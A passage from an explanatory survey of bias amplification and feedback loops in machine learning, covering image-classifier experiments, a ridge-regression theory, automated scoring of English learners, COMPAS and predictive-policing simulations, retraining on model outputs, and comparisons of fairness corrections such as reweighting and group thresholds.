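Amplification depended strongly on how easy the group was to recognise compared with the correct label. Inversion is easy to detect, and the networks relied on it heavily early in training. They quickly became accurate on images that fitted the pattern but did badly on the exceptions. Amplification then declined as they learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that inversion was the label and the object was the group, the networks *reduced* the bias early in training.

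Another experiment used images that blended two pictures, one that determined the label and one that determined the group. The networks narrowed the gap when the group picture was faint and widened it when that picture dominated. This fits the previous section's finding that biased labels do more damage when strong proxies reveal who belongs to which group.

The smallest and largest networks both amplified bias more than those in between. The researchers suggest that small networks can learn only the easy clue, while large ones learn both clues and use group membership to make more confident predictions. Amplification was lowest when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was 0.00052, but accuracy was highest at 0.00019.

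More training data reduced amplification once the dataset was large enough. Very small datasets also produced little amplification, probably because the networks memorised accidental patterns instead of learning the bias. Amplification was only weakly linked to overconfidence. Among larger networks, the more overconfident ones amplified bias more, but among the smallest, the more overconfident ones amplified it less.

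These experiments show that the same biased data can lead to very different amounts of amplification, but not how much to expect in hiring or lending. Group membership there is rarely as obvious as an inverted image and is usually related to other characteristics.

### A theory of when gaps grow or shrink

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analysed a case simple enough to solve mathematically in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. Their model is ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. They added a step that mixes the features at random, so they could vary the number of adjustable parameters to imitate neural networks of different sizes. Each of the two groups has its own spread of features, true relation between features and outcome, and amount of random noise in the labels.

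The theory compares one model trained on both groups with a separate model for each. Let R₁ and R₂ be the average squared errors for the two groups, f the shared model, and f₁ and f₂ the separate ones.

- Gap with separate models: EDD = |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|
- Gap with a shared model: ODD = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)|
- Amplification: ADD = ODD / EDD

If the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14, and the shared model has errors of 0.08 and 0.16, the gap doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 and ADD is 2. Any value above 1 counts as amplification. ADD differs from the measures above because it compares errors rather than rates of favourable decisions, and its baseline is another set of models rather than the training data.

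The main theorem gives the shared model's error for each group s when the dataset is very large:

R_s(f) ≈ B_s(f) + V_s(f)

V_s(f) = φ × (σ₁²h₁ + σ₂²h₂)

B is the error that would remain without noise in the labels, for example because one model cannot fit two different relations. V is the error the noise causes. φ is the number of features per training example, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the amounts of noise in the two groups' labels. h₁ and h₂ depend on the spread of the features, the size of the model, the penalty and the group s under test. Because both noise terms appear in the formula, noisy labels in one group can cause errors for the other. A second theorem gives the error of each group's separate model by letting that group's share of the data approach 100% in the same formulas.

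The calculations show that a shared model can amplify a gap even when the groups are the same size. With more features than examples, amplification peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of examples. It can also be very large when the numbers of features and examples are similar and the model has many more parameters than either.

The gap shrinks in other conditions. If the true relation is the same in both groups but one has noisier labels, a separate model for the noisy group will do badly, while a shared model can learn from the cleaner labels and do about equally well on both. The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits that they coloured red or green at random. They deliberately mislabelled 5% of the red images and 25% of the green ones. As the theory predicted, a shared neural network had a much smaller gap than two separate networks.

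A low ADD is not always an improvement. With two equal groups, the theory predicts shrinkage at a certain model size partly because the errors of the *separate* models differ most there. ADD can also fall because the better-off group starts to do worse.

The theory and the image experiments seem to conflict on short training. In the theory, the shared and separate models have about the same gap at that stage, but Hall and colleagues saw the strongest amplification early on. The two use different measures, so both could be right. The theory requires features that roughly follow bell curves, and its simplified network can't represent everything a real one learns.

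### Automated scoring of English learners

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for amplification in eighth-grade students' short written answers on the California Science Test. Human raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers. On a typical question, fewer than 4% of English learners' answers received the top score, so a scoring model would have very few strong answers in an English learner's style to learn from.

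The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each and trained BERT, a language model, on 1% of the training pool, or about 1,400 answers per question. This left enough data to test it on many high-scoring English learners. They took the gap in top scores under the model and subtracted the gap under the human raters, but skipped the step in Wang and Russakovsky's formula that halves the result.

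The model widened the gap on all five questions, by 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points. These increases were 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gaps and were statistically significant over ten training runs per question. The gap widened even though the model's answers matched the human raters' 89% to 94% of the time.

The increase has two sources. The model can wrongly award top scores more often to other students than to English learners, or wrongly withhold them more often from English learners:

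BiasAmp = (FP_other − FP_learner) + (FN_learner − FN_other)

FP and FN are the shares of a whole group's answers that the model wrongly upgrades or downgrades.

If a shortage of examples caused the problem, adding strong answers by English learners should reduce it. When the researchers added 20 real ones per question, amplification fell from 0.97 to 0.25 points on one question and fell less on two others, but it barely changed on the fourth and rose slightly on the fifth. The shortage is probably only part of the explanation.

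The 1% sample was deliberately small, so a model trained on all the answers might amplify less. The study also treated the human scores as correct. If raters penalised English learners for their language rather than their science, some of the original gap would be unfair too.

Recent work also points to causes besides a lack of examples. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) trained a model to outline tumours, using equal numbers of patients from each age group but biased labels. The age gap still widened. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examined diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Changing the settings for this process could increase or reduce the bias in the images without retraining the model. As with the cut-off in the hiring example, some of the amplification came from how people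 used the model after training.

### COMPAS as a test of the concept

Wang and Russakovsky applied their measure to COMPAS, the risk score at the centre of the ProPublica dispute. They found that amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off, but that false positive rates differed greatly between groups at all realistic cut-offs. They say the low amplification is unsurprising because the developers designed the score to be calibrated for each group.

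Calibration alone can't explain it, because the scores in the 60/40 example were calibrated too. ProPublica's cut-off doesn't look so harmless either. In its counts, the rearrest rates of Black and white defendants differed by 12 points, but COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants above "low", a gap of 24 points. The gap doubled, but this is only 0.06 on Wang and Russakovsky's scale, which might look close to zero on a chart.

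Two other analyses of the COMPAS data report amplification. Plecko and Bareinboim found that a cut-off at a 50% chance of reoffending added to the racial disparity in the underlying scores. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* trained a logistic regression on the dataset and compared disparate impact ratios, where 100% means equal treatment. The ratio was 48% in the data and 37% in the model's output, which the article reports as about 21% more disparity. However, its causal tests treat the COMPAS score as the outcome, so they cannot show whether COMPAS exaggerated differences in rearrest.

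A model can have unequal error rates across groups even if it doesn't amplify bias at all. In the invented hiring table at the start, the model recommended exactly as many people in each group as did well, so it amplified nothing, but its false positive rates were 30% and 13%. Mistakes can also cancel out within a group. A scoring model that wrongly downgraded 3% of English learners' answers and wrongly upgraded another 3% would leave their share of top scores unchanged, but the downgraded students would still get lower scores than they deserved.

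A value of zero means that the model has not widened the gap in favourable decisions at that cut-off. If the gap is still unfair, the developer should examine the data next.

The model that copied the biased recruiters' decisions has a BiasAmp of zero. The one that recommended every qualified person scores −0.05, because it removes the 10-point gap in the records. Hall and colleagues make the general point that if one group received the preferred outcome more often in the past, zero amplification requires that the group keep receiving it more often.

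Sometimes it isn't clear what a model should be compared with. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that filled in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Its answers amplified gender bias by 0.14 when compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", but reduced it by 0.13 when compared with the actual numbers of men and women in those jobs in the United States.

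## When a model's decisions produce its next training data

The amplification described so far happens in a single round of training. Organisations often retrain their models, and some of the new data may exist only because of what the old model recommended. In a feedback loop, a model's decisions change the data or the people it later learns from. This can turn a small disparity into a large one, but some loops reduce disparities instead.

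### Five types of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by what the decision changes. It also simulates each type on an imaginary video platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In all but one simulation, average interest in a certain video, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. The platform recommended the video to everyone whose predicted interest was above 0.5.

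| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result of the simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Who takes part next time | People with non-native accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | The two groups' interests moved further apart |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score | An initial underestimate of group 2's interest disappeared |
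| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayments only from people it approved | Prediction errors vanished quickly for group 1 and slowly for group 2 |
| Outcome | The outcome being predicted | A borrower rated as risky pays more interest, which makes default more likely | The model came to overestimate group 1's interest and underestimate group 2's, by about 0.2 each |

The individual loop enlarged an existing disparity. The sampling and outcome loops created new ones, and the feature loop removed one. The model loop, which arises from selective labels, preserved group 2's disadvantage for a long time, until noise in the data led the platform to recommend the video to a few of the group's members, whose clicks corrected the model.

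We can't predict whether a loop will do harm from its type alone, because these effects depend on the details of each simulation. The feature loop corrected the error because every new click measured interest accurately. If the platform had recorded group 2's clicks less reliably, the error might have remained.

Individual loops are especially relevant to historical bias because a model's decisions change the people they are about, so even a perfectly accurate new dataset would contain the effects of earlier decisions.

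### Why patrols can run away

Predictive policing software uses crime records to forecast where crime will happen. Police patrol those places, find crimes there and add them to the records. This creates a feedback loop, because officers can only discover crimes where they go.

Ensign and colleagues analysed it in 2018 with an urn model, a standard tool of probability theory. As Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, the problem is to send one officer to one of two neighbourhoods. The model works as follows:

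1. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and blue for district B.
2. Each day the police department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the officer finds a crime on every visit to either district. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so district A has a 67% chance of the next visit. After a second red the chance is 75%, and after a third it is 80%. The probability of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 25%, and the probability of three blues is the same. So after three days, half of all cities that start this way will have an 80/20 split in the urn, although both districts have the same amount of crime.

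Each city's split eventually settles, but early luck determines where. The more records a city starts with, the less luck matters and the more the initial records do. If past policing gave district A two-thirds of the records, A will keep two-thirds of the patrols on average. So when the districts have equal crime, the loop on average preserves historical bias rather than correcting it.

A small difference in crime changes this result. Suppose each district starts with 10 records, and the department divides 100 patrols per round between the districts in proportion to their records. Patrols find a crime 60% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B. The table uses averages instead of random draws.

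| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | Total records, A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 and 35.0 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 23.3 | 72.0 and 58.3 |
| 3 | 55.2 | 44.8 | 33.1 | 22.4 | 105.1 and 80.7 |
| 4 | 56.6 | 43.4 | 33.9 | 21.7 | 139.1 and 102.4 |

If patrols were proportional to crime, A would get 54.5% of them. A passes that level in the third round, and its share reaches about 61% after 10 rounds, 70% after 100 and 78% after 1,000, and keeps rising towards 100%. The records grow like two savings accounts with different interest rates, where the account with the higher rate eventually holds nearly all the money, however small the difference.

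The runaway is slow here because the two districts have similar crime rates and the department splits its patrols between them. If it sent every patrol to the district with more records, discovering just one more crime in A than in B would end patrols in B permanently. This would repeat the cut-off effect from the previous section every day.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol, but Ensign and colleagues found that these reports do not eliminate it. To correct the loop, they propose that when officers discover a crime in one district, the department add it to the records with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols, and discard it otherwise.

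For example, if A gets 80 patrols and B gets 20, officers find 48 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps 20% of the crimes found in A (9.6) and 80% of those found in B (8). The ratio is 1.2, the same as the ratio between the crime rates (60% to 50%). Any other split of the patrols would give the same ratio, so A's share of patrols settles at 54.5%.

The correction works only while both districts get some patrols. It also adjusts only for the number of patrols, so it would not help if officers recorded more offences in one district for the same behaviour.

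### From Oakland to Baltimore

Public debate about these loops began with an earlier simulation in *To predict and serve?* (2016). Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) studied PredPol, a commercial program with an algorithm adapted from earthquake research. They ran a published version of the algorithm on Oakland's 2010 drug crime records (Science News, *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*).

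The records were already uneven, with about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard as in other places, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Lum and Isaac compared the records with estimates of drug crime based on where people live. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

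That result shows historical bias passing through a model. The loop appeared under the assumption that police would find additional crime in the targeted places. The algorithm then recommended those places more and more. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) adds that the loop would occur even if the original data were representative.

A later simulation supports that last point. Semsar and colleagues describe work by Chapman and others, who ran PredPol on crimes scattered at random and saw hotspots form after 48 days. No hotspots formed when they removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues object that police went only to the ten top-ranked regions, so limited resources, rather than the algorithm, might have caused the hotspots. But real departments have limited resources too, so the objection is more about what causes the loop than whether it exists.

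PredPol's defence was that its algorithm used no data on race. In a segregated city, however, location is a strong proxy for it.

Semsar and colleagues asked a question that Lum and Isaac had not: is predictive policing worse than what it replaces? They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting on 1 January 2019, with three systems:

- PredPol, in which each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby.
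- A short-term hotspot map, which shows where crimes were densest in the past month.
- A long-term hotspot map, which uses at least a year of crimes and so has about the same data as PredPol.

Each system ran in eight scenarios, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without crimes reported by residents, and with either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, two had 75%, and so on. Each scenario ran 20 times.

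PredPol did better than the hotspot maps on average. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five scenarios measured by their average share of police, and in six measured by police relative to crime.

But PredPol also tended to get worse faster. Inequality in policing between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight scenarios under PredPol, six under the short-term map and three under the long-term map. By the last day, the long-term map was detecting the most crime in six scenarios. A city could therefore choose a different system after testing them for a month than after testing them for several years.

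These results agree with the earlier work that feedback concentrates police, but they differ on which neighbourhoods receive the extra patrols. PredPol's patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used records of all crimes, but towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults. The Oakland finding therefore depends on the city and the type of crime. This is unsurprising, since Lum and Isaac chose drug offences, whose records depend heavily on where police look.

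Disparities also grew less steadily than in the urn model. Under PredPol, the racial gap in police share grew in only four of the eight scenarios. Whenever a racial gap shrank, patrols had started out favouring one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's. Semsar and colleagues suspect that the gap would have reopened in the opposite direction if the simulation had continued, but they did not test this. The two results are compatible because the urn model keeps crime rates fixed, while Baltimore's real crime pattern changed during the year.

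The simulation treats the city's crime database as a complete list of crimes, so it can show the bias the loop adds but not the bias already in the records. It also assumes that residents report 40% of crimes in every area. In a simulation of Bogotá that Semsar and colleagues cite, districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their true crime rate. Reports from residents can slow a loop, but they can also introduce their own bias.

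### Retraining on a model's own outputs

A loop can also form even if nobody acts on a prediction. If people use a model to label photographs or write text and then post the results online, developers may train the next model on those results.

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses. The pictures don't show which, but two-thirds are labeled "nurse". As in the 60/40 hiring example, the most accurate model will label every new picture "nurse". If the new pictures double the size of the dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the new pictures "nurse" keeps the share at 67% but is less accurate.

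They proved a limit on how far such a loop can go. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k, and developers retrain the model on everything collected so far. Let δ be the most that one round of training can move a chosen measure, such as the share of pictures labelled "nurse", away from its value in the training data. Then, on average over repeated runs:

distance from the human-labelled data ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

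With m = 1,000, k = 4,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 5 × 0.01, or 0.05. If people label 67% of the pictures "nurse", the model's average share will stay between 62% and 72%, however many times the developers retrain it.

A simplified case, in which each model learns only from the latest 5,000 examples, shows where the factor of 5 comes from. The first model is off by up to 0.01. It labels 80% of the next examples, so those data are off by up to 0.008, and training can add another 0.01, for a total of 0.018. The next round gives 0.8 × 0.018 + 0.01, or 0.0244. Each increase is a fifth smaller than the one before, and the total approaches 0.05, which is 5 times the original 0.01. Keeping the old data slows the growth but doesn't change the limit. Without new human labels (m = 0), the formula gives no limit.

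The guarantee requires that δ hold for any labels the data might later have and not increase as the dataset grows. Developers can't fully check this. Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model's error, which can underestimate it, and tested the formula in three experiments.

In the first experiment, half of the images in a collection showed dogs. Models labelled 80% of the new images in each round, and over about 90 rounds the share of images they classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Their accuracy improved by 1.6 points because they had more data, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the shift.

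The second used imSitu, the image collection in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification. For activities that usually involved women, women made up 70% of the people in the data but 90% of the first model's predictions. Here δ is about 0.2, and five times that is 1, so the formula allows any result. The share reached 97% after 16 rounds, and 95% even when people labelled half of the new images. The share of men also rose for activities that usually involved men.

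In the third experiment, the researchers retrained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own sentence completions and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model used beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per completion, exceeding the formula's limit. With a method that picks words partly at random, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Beam search doesn't meet the conditions of the proof, because it favours likely text instead of reproducing the variety in the data.

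Training the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it overfitted its data, lowered the final average to 0.8. It also made the text less coherent and raised the rate at which the model repeated its training data from 11% to 25%.

The formula doesn't show what happens when models learn only from synthetic data, meaning data that other models generated. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) followed many generations of such models and found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline, even when the original dataset was unbiased. This is compatible with Taori and Hashimoto's result, because their limit depends on a steady supply of human labels.

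A recent experiment had more mixed results. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The researchers then had it write new biographies and trained it on them, repeating this five times. In one version the model continued the opening words of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new ones after seeing three examples. The gap score below summarises differences in true positive rates between men and women when the model identifies professions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

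| Round | Gap, real openings | MMLU, real openings | Gap, three examples | MMLU, three examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

The researchers conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in both versions while MMLU scores barely moved. The later rounds are less clear. In the version with real openings, both measures got worse together. In the version with three examples, the gap returned almost to its original size, but the model's accuracy at identifying professions fell from 80% to 72%, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to the model becoming worse for everyone.

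They also stress that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, kept improving. But they measured it on each round's training data, most of which the model had generated, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model still worked well.

### Evidence from outside simulations

Most of this evidence comes from simulations whose designers chose the assumptions that produce the feedback loops, so one could reasonably question whether the loops matter in practice.

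The Markup (2021), which audited where PredPol's predictions fell, reports that independent reviews of predictive policing are rare because the companies have not released their raw data. It also points out that Lum and Isaac's study did not use actual predictions.

The most direct field test was a randomised trial in Los Angeles. On some days an algorithm of the type PredPol used chose 20 hotspots for patrols, and on other days human analysts chose them. Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two sets of days. This is evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more biased than the analysts did.

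We can't learn much about the loop from this trial, however. Semsar and colleagues note that it did not examine how police were concentrated after long use of the algorithm. The analysts may also have relied on the same skewed records, in which case the two methods could be equally biased. Mohler helped develop the algorithm, so an independent replication would be useful.

There is field evidence that the retraining loop can start. Taori and Hashimoto cite work on machine translation and speech recognition in which the output of earlier models had already entered the training data. To learn how much this changed any disparity between groups, researchers would have to compare successive versions of a deployed model with data that no model had influenced.

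The main reason to take feedback loops seriously is therefore their mechanism. Police record crimes where they patrol, and lenders see repayments only from people who got loans. The size of the effect in any real system is much less certain.

### What makes a loop stable

The models above suggest that a loop is more likely to stay under control if much of the new data arrives regardless of the model's decisions, as human labels do in Taori and Hashimoto's formula. It also helps if developers correct for how much attention each group received, and if the model reproduces the proportions in its data instead of always choosing the likeliest answer. Deterrence, which the Baltimore simulation left out, could help too. Pagan and colleagues describe models in which incidents fall where inspectors go and rise where they don't, which would draw attention back to neglected places.

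A stable feedback loop can still be unfair. In control theory, a stable system settles at a predictable point, and Pagan and colleagues' sampling loop settled with group 2 at 9% of the platform's users.

Microsoft Research's *When bias begets bias* gives an example from university admissions. Qualified students in one group score above 1200 on an entrance test, and those in another score above 1500. A university that sets its threshold at 1400 gives the first group less reason to invest in becoming qualified. Fewer of its members do, and the university responds by raising the threshold to 1500, which discourages them further. Retraining will not fix this, because the new rule fits the new data. In the researchers' model, subsidising the disadvantaged group's investment raises its qualification rate in the long run. Using a separate rule for each group can help or hurt.

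Small assumptions can also determine whether a disparity fades. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two identical groups competing for college places over many generations. The college always admits the best-qualified people and treats both groups equally, and attending improves a person's chance of being highly qualified afterwards. Chance alone repeatedly opens gaps between the groups, but on average they close again. Gaps left by past discrimination also close, but more slowly when college improves people's prospects more.

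The researchers then gave members of whichever group was ahead a slightly better chance of becoming or staying highly qualified, for example through better networks. This single change gave one group a lasting advantage, even though the groups had started out identical and the college had never treated them differently.

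## What fairness corrections to predictive models achieve

A developer who finds an unfair gap in a model's decisions can change the training data (pre-processing), the training objective (in-processing), or how the model's scores are turned into decisions (post-processing). For each method, the developer must choose a fairness measure, and because the measures conflict, a correction that meets one will often fail to meet another.

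### Reweighting the data

Reweighting makes some training records count more than others. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 500 qualified people. Past recruiters accepted all the qualified people in group A but only 200 of those in group B, and they rejected everyone else. The application forms show who is qualified, but nothing in them distinguishes the 300 qualified people in group B who were rejected from the 200 who were accepted. Because most of group B's qualified people are wrongly labeled as rejections, the model that best predicts the recruiters' decisions rejects all 500.

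*Recovering from Biased Data* gives a weight for the accepted people in group B that makes the odds of acceptance equal in both groups:

weight = (500/500) / (200/800) = 4

The 200 acceptances now count as 800, more than the 300 rejections, so the model recommends all 500 qualified people. It still rejects unqualified people because the recruiters never accepted any of them.

This works only if the two groups are really equally qualified. If the 300 rejected people looked qualified on paper but could not do the job, the same weight would make the model recommend them anyway.

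Reweighting can also fail when two biases cancel out in the acceptance rate. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and group B has 1,200 people. The data lack records for two-thirds of its 900 unqualified people, and the recruiters rejected half of its 300 qualified people. The remaining 600 records contain 150 acceptances, or 25%, which is the correct rate. Reweighting therefore assigns a weight of 1, which changes nothing, even though half of the qualified people have the wrong label.

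### A penalty in the training objective

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, add a penalty for treating the groups differently:

loss = prediction error + η × (average score in group A − average score in group B)²

The developer chooses η, which sets how heavily training penalizes the gap between the groups' average scores. If the average scores are 0.40 and 0.30 and η is 10,000, the penalty is 100. Halving the gap would reduce the penalty to 25, so training will halve it if the prediction error rises by less than 75. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal acceptance rates, because different shares of each group can still score above the cut-off.

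Because the penalty doesn't use labels, a developer can calculate it for people whose outcomes nobody recorded, such as applicants the employer never hired. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes another in-processing method, which adds a second model trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's predictions.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt and colleagues choose a threshold for each group without changing the trained model. In the invented example below, the scores are calibrated, so 80% of the people who score 0.8 would do well in the job.

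| Score | Group A: people (would do well) | Group B: people (would do well) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 250 (200) | 50 (40) |
| 0.6 | 250 (150) | 175 (105) |
| 0.4 | 250 (100) | 250 (100) |
| 0.2 | 250 (50) | 525 (105) |
| Total | 1,000 (500) | 1,000 (350) |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the employer accepts 350 of the 500 good candidates in group A, but only 145 of the 350 in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.3 adds the 250 people who score 0.4. This raises group B's true positive rate to 70%, the same as group A's, and satisfies equal opportunity. Of the 250, 100 will do well and 150 will not, so the employer makes 50 more mistakes overall.

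| Rule | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Correct decisions out of 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of 0.5 for both | 70%, 41% | 30%, 12% | 1,415 |
| 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 35% | 1,365 |
| The same, adjusted to meet equalised odds | 70%, 70% | 35%, 35% | 1,338 |

Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. The employer cannot use these scores to find 70% of the good candidates in group B with fewer false positives, so it has to make more mistakes in group A. It could reject a random 22% of the people in group A who score 0.6 and accept a random 32% of those who score 0.4.

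Hardt and colleagues calculated how much such rules would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower's chance of repayment is above 82%. A single threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The data recorded default on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan, so the percentages are a better guide to how the rules rank than to how much a real lender would lose.

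Setting a separate threshold for each group doesn't require retraining the model, but the institution has to know each applicant's group and use it openly, which may be illegal in some settings.

### Which method works best

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats a common view that in-processing usually offers the best trade-off, because training can balance accuracy and fairness together. Cruz and Hardt (2023) reached a different conclusion in the largest direct test, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, for which they trained 11,000 models on six datasets. Five of the datasets came from the American Community Survey and had 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. Cruz and Hardt compared four ordinary types of model, alone and combined with five pre-processing and in-processing methods. This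 made 20 types, and they trained 50 versions of each on every dataset.

Earlier comparisons had two faults. Researchers usually set thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, while the rival methods left some of the gap and so kept more accuracy. The methods also started from different models, so a method could look better just because its underlying scores were more accurate.

Cruz and Hardt solved the first problem by calculating the best thresholds for any permitted gap. They solved the second with unprocessing, which removes a fairness correction by resetting the thresholds for accuracy alone. Suppose a fair model is 78% accurate and an ordinary one 80%. We can't tell which is better, because the fair one has a smaller gap. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy only to 79%, its underlying scores are worse than the ordinary model's, and the ordinary model with suitable thresholds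 should match or beat it at the same level of fairness.

On each dataset, the researchers chose the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and applied group thresholds to it. At every level of fairness, the adjusted model matched or beat all 1,000 models, within the margin of error. Pre-processing gave poor trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Two in-processing methods did better, though one took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

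The other methods can still be useful. On three of the five census datasets, a fairness method produced the most accurate model, apparently by finding better scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time may be one reason.

Hardt helped invent the threshold method, but he and Cruz published their code and results, so others can check them. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this outcome, because Hardt and colleagues proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, the right thresholds will produce decisions close to the best possible under equalised odds. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where good scores are harder to get than from tables of facts. They also left out methods without usable public code.

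More recent work has not settled the question. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduced FairPrep, software for comparing pre-processing methods, because these still lacked standard tests. Many developers prefer to intervene earlier than Cruz and Hardt's results suggest they should. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that 44.8% of the GitHub projects it examined used in-processing and 37.9% used pre-processing.

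### Does fairness cost accuracy?

*FairRF* (2026) states the usual view that making a model fairer generally makes its predictions less effective. Adding a fairness condition can't improve a model's fit to its training data. But as the example of the biased recruiters showed, a better fit to biased labels can mean worse decisions.

Wick and colleagues tested this with data for which they knew both the true and the biased labels. Some of the data were entirely artificial. The rest came from the COMPAS records, where they treated rearrest as the truth and added label bias. They also removed some of these records so that the groups had equal rearrest rates. They then trained an ordinary model and three fair ones on the biased labels.

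The fair models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate against the true labels, and their advantage on the true labels grew with the amount of bias. The ABCFair experiments on school performance found the same reversal without having to simulate the bias.

The effect of fairness corrections on accuracy depends on whether the groups really are alike. When Wick and colleagues kept the original difference in rearrest rates, the corrections at first reduced accuracy, even on the true labels. The corrections improved accuracy only once the researchers had added enough label bias to outweigh the real difference.

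The researchers also removed some of one group's positive examples from the training data. Reweighting and the ordinary penalty then overcorrected, making the model unfair to the other group, because both relied on the distorted data. Calculating the penalty on a representative, unlabeled sample of people kept acceptance rates nearly equal between the groups and improved accuracy.

*Recovering from Biased Data* proves that a fairness constraint can sometimes undo label bias completely. In the reweighting example, the best model recommends all 500 qualified people in each group. Measured against the biased records, that model makes 300 mistakes, while a model that rejects everyone in group B makes only 200. Ordinary training therefore chooses the wrong model.

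Equal opportunity forbids this, because a model that accepts none of the recorded positives in group B must also accept none in group A, which brings the total to 700 mistakes. The best model is allowed because it accepts every recorded positive in both groups. It is now the most accurate option, even though the labels are still wrong.

Equalised odds would reject the best model because it accepts 300 of the 800 people in group B who are recorded as unqualified and none of those in group A. Demographic parity would also reject it when records are missing. If half of the qualified people in group B are absent from the data, the best model accepts a third of the people recorded in group B and half of those in group A.

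The proof for equal opportunity assumes that the groups have equal base rates and that the biased recruiters rejected qualified people at random. If the recruiters mostly rejected people with career gaps, for example, a model could learn that pattern. Under these assumptions, the method works for any amount of bias if group B is at most a third of the population and the best model is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and other constraints, provided the best model is fair to begin with.

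### Restricting what the model can see

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) try to stop a model from learning label bias by controlling its features. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as correct. They created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by the same average amount, which they varied from 0 to 2.5 points.

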